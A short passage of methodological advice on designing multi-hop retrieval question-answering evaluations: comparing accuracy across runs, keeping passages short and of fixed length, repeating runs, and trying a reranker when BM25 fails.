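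If accuracy is much higher in the fourth run than in the third, many questions probably require several documents, at least for that model. A further drop in the last run reflects the difficulty of searching. A researcher who compared only the second and last runs could not separate the need for several documents from the difficulty of searching.

Passages should also be short and of a fixed length. A single web page can contain every fact in a chain, and a model that answers from that page may have combined facts within it but hasn't combined documents. Repeating each run also helps because answers to long-document questions can be unstable, as they were in REALHOP's tests.

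If the one-search control fails with BM25, a reranker is worth trying before drawing conclusions about the questions. On the one-hop NoLiMa questions, that change alone would have moved the right passage from as low as 307th place to first.
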